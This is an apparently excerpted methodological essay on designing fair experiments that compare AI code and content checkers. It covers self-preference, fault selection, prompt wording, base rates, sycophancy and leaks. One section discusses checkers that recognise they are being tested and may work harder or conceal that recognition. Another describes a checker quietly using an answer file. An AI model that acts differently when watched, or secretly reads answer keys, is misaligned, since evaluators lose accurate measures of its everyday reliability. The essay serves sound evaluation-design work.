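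There is more evidence about the artifact's author, though it comes from natural errors. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, had six small open models answer questions about medical images, then had every model judge wrong answers from all six. Each judge worked in a fresh session and wasn't told which model had written the answer.

All six judges were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors. After adjusting for some judges being more lenient and some models' errors being harder to detect, the odds ratio was between 2.32 and 8.53, depending on the judge. At these ratios, a judge that would accept half of a group of wrong answers written by other models would accept about 70% to 90% of comparable wrong answers it had written itself.

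One reason may be that the models repeat their mistakes. When they answered the question again without seeing the wrong answer, 79% of the new answers matched the original error or were compatible with it. However, the comparison across authors covered only wrong answers, so a model that was more inclined to accept anything it had written, right or wrong, would show the same effect. Experimenters can check for this by including correct artifacts from each author.

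*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in text problems, such as mathematics and general knowledge. The study measured how much accuracy would improve if a system kept only the answers that a checking model accepted. The improvement was usually largest when the checker came from a different family from the model that wrote the answers, and smallest when a model checked its own. Even across families, a checker accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled its own.

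Part of this pattern may come from how capable the model being checked is. A strong model that checks its own work sees only a strong model's errors, but when it checks other families it also sees the errors of weaker models. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the more capable Qwen3-32B.

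The second author comes from the same developer as the checker, so that pair alone can't separate the effect of a shared model family from the effect of the author's capability. But nearly all the checkers had more trouble detecting errors by stronger authors, in all three subject areas. Weaker models more often contradicted themselves or made other visible slips, while stronger models could build a consistent argument on an early mistake. Capability therefore explains some of the apparent disadvantage of checking a related model. It doesn't readily explain Jin's result, because that analysis allowed for differences between the authors.

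There is less evidence on code. In clementzach's small test, models were also less likely to detect bugs in their own programs. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, had current coding models judge finished code without telling them who wrote it. The models were right only 53% of the time, so even then, errors that coding agents leave behind can be hard to detect.

The agents also tested their code before submitting it, which could have removed the errors they found easiest to catch. The remaining errors would then be especially hard for a related checker that used similar tests. But Cuadron and Gupta found that the agents' own tests barely reduced the chance of a mistake, so this selection may have had little effect in their experiment.

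These results may not apply to planted faults. A model usually makes a natural error without detecting it, whereas a planted fault is a deliberate change. A checker may therefore accept its own natural errors and still catch the faults it planted. An experiment that uses one model to write both the artifact and the faults can't separate these effects.

The artifact author can also affect the false-alarm count. Suppose Claude writes an artifact with natural faults, then overlooks them as a reviewer, while GPT reports them. Under Song's scoring, GPT's correct reports count as false alarms, so the score could favour Claude even if the planted faults favoured neither model.

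### Remedies and their limits

The simplest way to avoid selecting against one checker is to keep every valid planted fault, including the easy ones. If that is too much work, the experimenter can keep all the faults that A misses and a random fifth of those it catches, then count each sampled fault five times. In the earlier example, the experimenter would review 440 faults instead of 1,000, and both checkers would return to an expected score of 70%. The results would be less precise than with the full set, because each sampled fault stands for five.

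A model outside the comparison can also select the faults, but its weaknesses need to differ from those of both checkers, or at least not favour either. If an outside model had A's strengths and weaknesses, its selection would produce the same 57% and 83%, even though A played no part.

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) describes a similar problem in systems that improve themselves, where one judge helps choose improvements and another checks the result. The first judge's error is *b* + ε, where *b* is a systematic bias and ε is noise. The second judge's error is λ*b* + ξ, where ξ is the rest of its error. λ is 0 if the second judge doesn't share the bias and 1 if it shares all of it. Choosing a judge from another family doesn't guarantee a λ of 0. Estimating λ requires a reference whose errors are unrelated to the judges' errors, such as a program that can test the result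 or a panel of experts. Similarly, an experimenter who uses an outside fault selector would need to compare what it misses with what each checker misses on an unselected set.

Another option is to apply the same selection rule to both checkers, but the choice of rule matters. Suppose there are 100 faults that only A can catch, 100 that only B can catch and 100 that neither can. Keeping only the faults that both miss treats the checkers equally, but it removes the 200 faults that only one of them can catch, which are what the experiment is meant to measure. Each checker's added catch rate therefore falls from 50% to zero.

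Keeping only the faults that at least one checker misses avoids this, but it can exaggerate the difference in overall recall. Suppose both checkers always catch 500 faults, only A catches another 400, and only B catches the remaining 100. A's true recall is 90% and B's is 60%, but without the 500 shared catches, their measured recall becomes 80% and 20%. The added catch rates stay the same in this example, so those are the results to report.

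Fresh runs are necessary after any selection, because the runs used for selection have already determined part of the outcome. If the experimenter also used the faults to improve a checker, the final comparison should use new faults too. Suppose that each of five versions of B's prompt has a 0.6 probability of catching each fault, as does A's only prompt. On 100 faults, the best of B's five will score about 66% by luck, while A will score about 60%. A fresh run would remove that luck. But the chosen prompt may also suit those particular faults, and only new faults can show whether it does. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) applies the same precaution to systems that repeatedly select improved versions of themselves, measuring their gains on test items that played no part in the selection.

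Using several fault authors reduces the influence of any one. They can include models from each checker's family, an unrelated model and people, and the experimenter can report results separately for each. Models from different companies may still share gaps in their knowledge, and people may plant errors that models rarely make. Recorded failures from several models can supply some of the faults these authors leave out, provided the experimenter doesn't choose them from the errors one of the checkers missed.

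Before either checker runs, the experimenter should fix the list of faults, the rule for removing invalid ones and the method for combining results from different authors. If somebody later questions a fault, a person who doesn't know which checker caught it should decide whether it stays. Fixing the list prevents the experimenter from changing it to suit the results, but it can't correct a bias already in the list. For example, if an experimenter tried A on a few practice faults, noticed that it missed omissions and then filled the final list with new omissions, the list would be biased against A before the experiment began.

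## What the checkers are told and what they can see

A checker may find most of the faults on a list or very few, depending on what the experimenter tells it. The experimenter can reveal that somebody planted errors, ask the checker to look for errors without revealing whether there are any, or simply give it an ordinary reviewing job. For the shop's function without its refund condition, the three prompts might be:

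| Degree of disclosure | Prompt | What a catch shows |
|---|---|---|
| Knows of planted errors | "Somebody planted one error in this function. Find it." | The checker can find the error when it knows there is one |
| Asked to look for errors | "Does this function meet the requirement? List any errors." | The checker can also decide whether anything is wrong |
| Ordinary job | "Review this change before we merge it." | The checker would report the error in everyday use |

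The third result is closest to what a buyer needs, but the other two help explain it. If a checker finds the missing refund condition only when told that there is an error, it has the necessary knowledge but doesn't otherwise apply it, so a better prompt may help more than a second checker.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Locally Deployed LLMs for Bug Detection* (2026) used full disclosure, with the words "It contains a bug" above every Python function. The aim was to test whether models could identify and explain a bug, and to stop them from scoring well by always answering that there was none. That is reasonable, but experimenters can't include bug-free functions as controls without lying to the checker, and without those controls they can't measure false alarms.

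Song used the second kind of prompt, asking reviewers to find errors if there were any, but also listed five things to check, one for each type of error planted. The reviewers therefore had a guide to the planted errors, although they weren't told so. Every reviewer got the same list, but the catch rates may be higher than they would have been with an open request.

### Naming the error, or saying that there is one

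Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, had two older open models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral Large, review 55 machine-learning papers containing 145 planted errors. The models caught 12.1% of the errors with an ordinary review prompt and 22.2% when the prompt also told them to check each paper's claims against its results, tables and figures. Alharbi gives no false-alarm rate, so part of the gain may come from the models raising more objections overall.

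When the models saw only the text, the more pointed prompt also narrowed the gap between them. Pixtral led by 18% to 11% with the ordinary prompt and by 25% to 22% with the more pointed one. The choice of prompt could therefore determine whether an experiment shows clearly which model is the better second checker.

More specific instructions are not always better. In Park and colleagues' study of moral explanations, the detection rate for omissions exceeded the false-alarm rate by 11 percentage points with the generic prompt, 59 with the list of error types and 40 with the question about omissions. The question about omissions also made the checker worse at everything else. Compared with the list, it lowered detection of contradictions from 98% to 82% and of invented details from 99% to 80%. An experimenter who names the planted type of error also gives the checker help that a buyer can't,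 because in ordinary use nobody knows which type to ask about.

A checker can catch many more faults when asked about a specific danger than when asked for an open review. In *The Bug That Shipped*, a blog post by Vagabond Research, five models wrote code for ten common tasks and reviewed their own work. Open reviews caught 13% of the serious failures that would occur in production, while questions about the specific danger caught all of them. One program ran scheduled jobs correctly on its own but would run every job twice if a company started two copies of it. Four of the five models never mentioned this in an open review, and the fifth mentioned it 8% of the time. When asked what would happen with two copies, all five explained the problem.

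A question like that nearly gives away the answer, so the 100% measures what the models know rather than what they would report unprompted. It would also hide the value of a second checker, because either model would leave the other nothing to catch. In open reviews, by contrast, the catch rate for another fault, which makes many programs retry a failed request at the same moment, ranged from 4% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 63% for Codex-5.3, though the rates aren't strictly comparable because each model reviewed its own code.

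A prompt can also make a checker less likely to report a fault. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) found that six models flagged both vulnerable and repaired files less often when the prompt called the code secure. Calling the code vulnerable made little difference to most of the models because they already flagged nearly every file.

### When faults are rare

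Experiments usually contain far more faulty artifacts than everyday work does, which makes a checker's rejections look more trustworthy than they will be. Suppose that a first checker rejects 80% of faulty artifacts and 20% of sound ones. A second checker then reviews whatever the first accepted, rejecting 40% of the faulty artifacts and 15% of the sound ones. These are the results for 1,000 artifacts:

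| Faulty artifacts | First checker: right and wrong rejections | Share right | Second checker: right and wrong rejections | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 and 100 | 80% | 40 and 60 | 40% |
| 100 | 80 and 180 | 31% | 8 and 108 | 7% |
| 20 | 16 and 196 | 7.5% | 1.6 and 118 | 1.3% |

The checkers are equally good in every row. The share of the first checker's rejections that are right still falls from 80% when half the artifacts are faulty to 7.5% when 2% are, because there are so many more sound artifacts to reject by mistake.

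The second checker's job is harder because the first has already removed most of the faulty artifacts. In the last row, someone would have to investigate about 75 of its rejections to find one real fault. An experimenter should therefore recalculate the results for the share of faulty artifacts the buyer expects, instead of reporting the experiment's share of correct rejections.

A buyer who doesn't know that share can estimate it. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) gives the relation

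share rejected = sensitivity × share faulty + false-alarm rate × (1 − share faulty).

If the first checker rejects 26% of everyday artifacts, the share of faulty ones is (0.26 − 0.20) ÷ (0.80 − 0.20) = 10%. This estimate is sensitive to the checker's false-alarm rate. If that rate were 24% on everyday work instead of 20%, the estimate would be less than 4%.

### Do checkers miss more when faults are rare?

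These calculations assume that a checker's sensitivity and false-alarm rate stay the same as faults become rarer, but people's rates change. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues suggested that when targets are rare, people mainly become more inclined to answer "no" and lose little of their ability to tell the images apart.

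Airport security software makes threats less rare by inserting pictures of weapons or bombs into X-ray images of real bags. After the screener responds, the software reveals that the threat was artificial. This gives screeners regular practice and lets their employer measure how many threats they catch, much as the artificial aircraft did for SAGE operators.

No published experiment seems to vary how often faults occur and measure how many an AI checker misses. The closest, *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (Mao, 2026), had three small models use a tool that failed between one time in five and one in 10,000. When the models had to explain each failure immediately, their explanations were longest, at about 28 words, when the tool failed one time in 20, and shorter when failures were rarer. But the study measured the length of the explanations and the models' stated confidence,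 not whether the models noticed the failures.

The human effect may not carry over to a checker that starts a fresh session for every artifact, because it has no memory of how many sound artifacts came before. The effect might appear if the checker reviews many artifacts in one session, or if the prompt mentions how common faults are.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) provides some evidence about the second case. Laubrock asked models whether people or AI had written German texts and told them how common each kind was. This information mainly changed how readily the models gave one answer, not how well they told the texts apart. Most models trained as assistants also overreacted to it.

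Suppose a checker considers an artifact 90% likely to be faulty when half of all artifacts are faulty. If it learns that only 2% are faulty, it should lower its estimate to about 16%, because the odds fall from 9:1 to 9:49. A checker that overreacts would go lower still and might accept faults it should have reported.

To test the first case, an experimenter could have a checker review 50 artifacts per session, with the same faulty artifact last in every session. Half of the earlier artifacts would be faulty in some sessions, and none would be in others. The experimenter should place the fault deliberately, since random draws produced no failures at Mao's three rarest failure rates. Measuring 200 faults this way would take 10,000 reviews for each frequency.

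People also tend to miss further targets once they have found one, which matters when an artifact contains several faults. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (2026) tested for this by having a Claude model and GPT-5.5 count targets in a picture. Neither undercounted, even in crowded pictures. Counting shapes is very different from reviewing code, so the result is only mildly reassuring.

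### Can a checker tell that it is in a test?

Models can often tell tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models whether records of AI conversations and tasks came from a test. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Laubrock cites a 2026 study by Heidari and colleagues, who followed one model through its training and found an internal signal of whether it was being tested. The signal was present before the model was trained to act as an assistant, and that training strengthened it.

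Asking the checker whether it suspected a test isn't a reliable way to find out. Laubrock could tell the human and AI texts apart well using the models' internal states, but poorly using their answers. A checker might likewise detect that it is in a test without reporting it.

A checker that recognises a test still doesn't know whether this artifact has a fault, or where. If it only becomes more suspicious, it will also reject more of the clean controls, and the change will show up as a higher false-alarm rate. But it may also work more carefully than usual, perhaps by tracing more of the code, and catch more faults without raising more false alarms. This wouldn't show up in the results on clean controls, and the experiment would overstate how well the checker does in everyday use. If only one of the two checkers behaves this way, the comparison between them will be wrong too.

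An experimenter can look for signs that a checker behaves differently when it recognises a test by presenting the same faults in two settings. In one, the checker gets a function on its own and a prompt that resembles an exam question. In the other, the function is part of a realistic code change with an ordinary request for a review. If the checker catches different faults in the two settings, that wouldn't prove it had recognised a test, because the settings also differ in how much there is to read. It would still show that results from the isolated function don't carry over to ordinary work.

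### When the second checker reads the first one's report

Some products let one AI reviewer see what others have found. In GitHub's Balanced and Max tiers, for instance, another AI reviewer checks the findings before the programmer sees them. Testing that arrangement is useful, but it doesn't measure the second checker separately, because that checker may repeat the first one's catches without having found them itself, or stop looking because the first checker approved the work.

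In the earlier invented example, the first checker, A, caught 120 of 200 faults. Suppose that the second, B, also reviews the artifacts with A's report in front of it:

| | B alone | B with A's report |
|---|---|---|
| Also reports A's catches | 80 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| Catches A's escapes | 30 of 80 | 18 of 80 |
| B's recall | 55% | 66.5% |
| Added catch rate | 37.5% | 22.5% |
| Phi correlation | 0.29 | 0.76 |

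When B reads A's report, B's recall improves, but it finds fewer of the faults that A missed. B copies many of A's catches and accepts some of A's omissions, so the higher correlation between their results doesn't mean that the two models have similar weaknesses.

Some weak evidence suggests that real checkers behave like this. Song describes an earlier pilot in which a model's later reviewing stages could see the previous conclusions and only confirmed them. In *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026), changing only the wording of the prompt reversed 40–72% of models' verdicts on whether code had certain design flaws. The most damaging prompts stated a false assumption as fact, and with them the models detected almost no flaws. A first checker's mistaken approval is also a false assumption, although a model may be more suspicious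 of it than of an instruction from its user. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports the result in its title from tests of 14 AI judges. If a convincing explanation can mislead a judge, showing the second checker the first checker's reasons may do more harm than showing it only the verdict.

A checker may not benefit from reading its own earlier report either. In its second review in the original conversation, Claude found fewer planted errors than in its first, and Song's earlier paper, *Cross-Context Review* (2026), shows that it found fewer of all five types. This offers little support for the paper's suggestion that a repeated review shifts attention between types of error.

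Comparing B's reviews with and without A's report requires several saved reports from A, because a single report may be unusually good or bad. B reviews each artifact twice in separate fresh sessions, once with one of the saved reports and once without. A second run of A should do the same, so that each arrangement has its own baseline. To isolate the effect of an approval, the experimenter can add a condition in which B always receives a report saying that A found no problems. Testing the reverse order requires new sessions, because a review B wrote after reading A's report doesn't show what B would have written if it had gone first.

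The clean controls matter here because a second checker may be useful mainly for removing the first one's false alarms. The experimenter should count how many it removes and how many real catches it rejects. If the product will pass reports from one checker to the next, the main result should come from that arrangement, and the separate reviews can help explain it.

Other material can also affect a checker. Alharbi's models caught fewer errors when they saw the papers' figures as well as the text. Under the ordinary prompt, Qwen's detection rate fell from 11% to 6% and Pixtral's from 18% to 14%. When the models saw only the text, half of their reviews described figures they had never received. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) proposes that longer records of how an AI model did its work make a reviewer more inclined to reject the work, which increases false alarms. Both checkers should therefore see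 the same material, unless they would receive different material in actual use.

### Leaks that reveal the planted faults

Even if the prompt reveals nothing, the checker may learn about a fault in other ways:

| Leak | What it can reveal | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer file within the checker's reach | Every fault | Give the checker a folder that contains only the review material, and log the files it opens |
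| Comments and file names | Which artifacts are faulty, or where | Keep them the same in faulty and clean copies |
| Version history | The line that changed | Remove the history, or make the fault part of the change under review |
| Fixed number of faults | When to stop looking | Vary the number at random, and include artifacts with none |
| Public test set | The original, correct text | Use artifacts newer than the checkers' training data |

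The first leak is the most serious and can be hard to rule out afterwards. Song, for example, doesn't record which folder GPT-5.4 could read. None of GPT-5.4's reports mentions an answer file, but a checker could use one without mentioning it. An experimenter can test for this leak by leaving a decoy file that lists an error the artifact doesn't contain. If the checker reports that error, it has probably read the file.

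File names can reveal which files are faulty. The collection that Alexopoulos and colleagues used marks vulnerable files "bad" and repaired ones "good", so they gave the models only the files' contents. Comments can also mislead a checker. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) found that superficial additions, such as a claim of authority, can make an AI judge accept incorrect code it had previously rejected. If the model that plants a fault also adds a reassuring comment, the experiment will partly measure how much comments sway each checker.

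Removing the version history takes away information that a reviewer in ordinary use might rely on to learn why a line is there. Where history matters, the experimenter can keep the real earlier versions and put the fault in the newest change, where a reviewer would normally look.

Using the same number of faults in every artifact does little harm if the checker sees one artifact per session and doesn't know the number. It does more harm when one session covers several artifacts, or when someone adjusts a checker's prompt on practice artifacts that all contain five faults. A prompt that asks for the five most serious problems would then do unusually well.

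Public artifacts are a problem even if the planted faults are new, because a checker may have memorized the originals. Alharbi avoided this by using papers submitted to a 2026 conference, whose deadline fell after both models' training data ended. The protection is temporary, since Alharbi has published the test set and later models may train on it. An experimenter who wants to reuse a set can keep a random part of it private. If a later checker does much better on the published part, it was probably trained on the answers.
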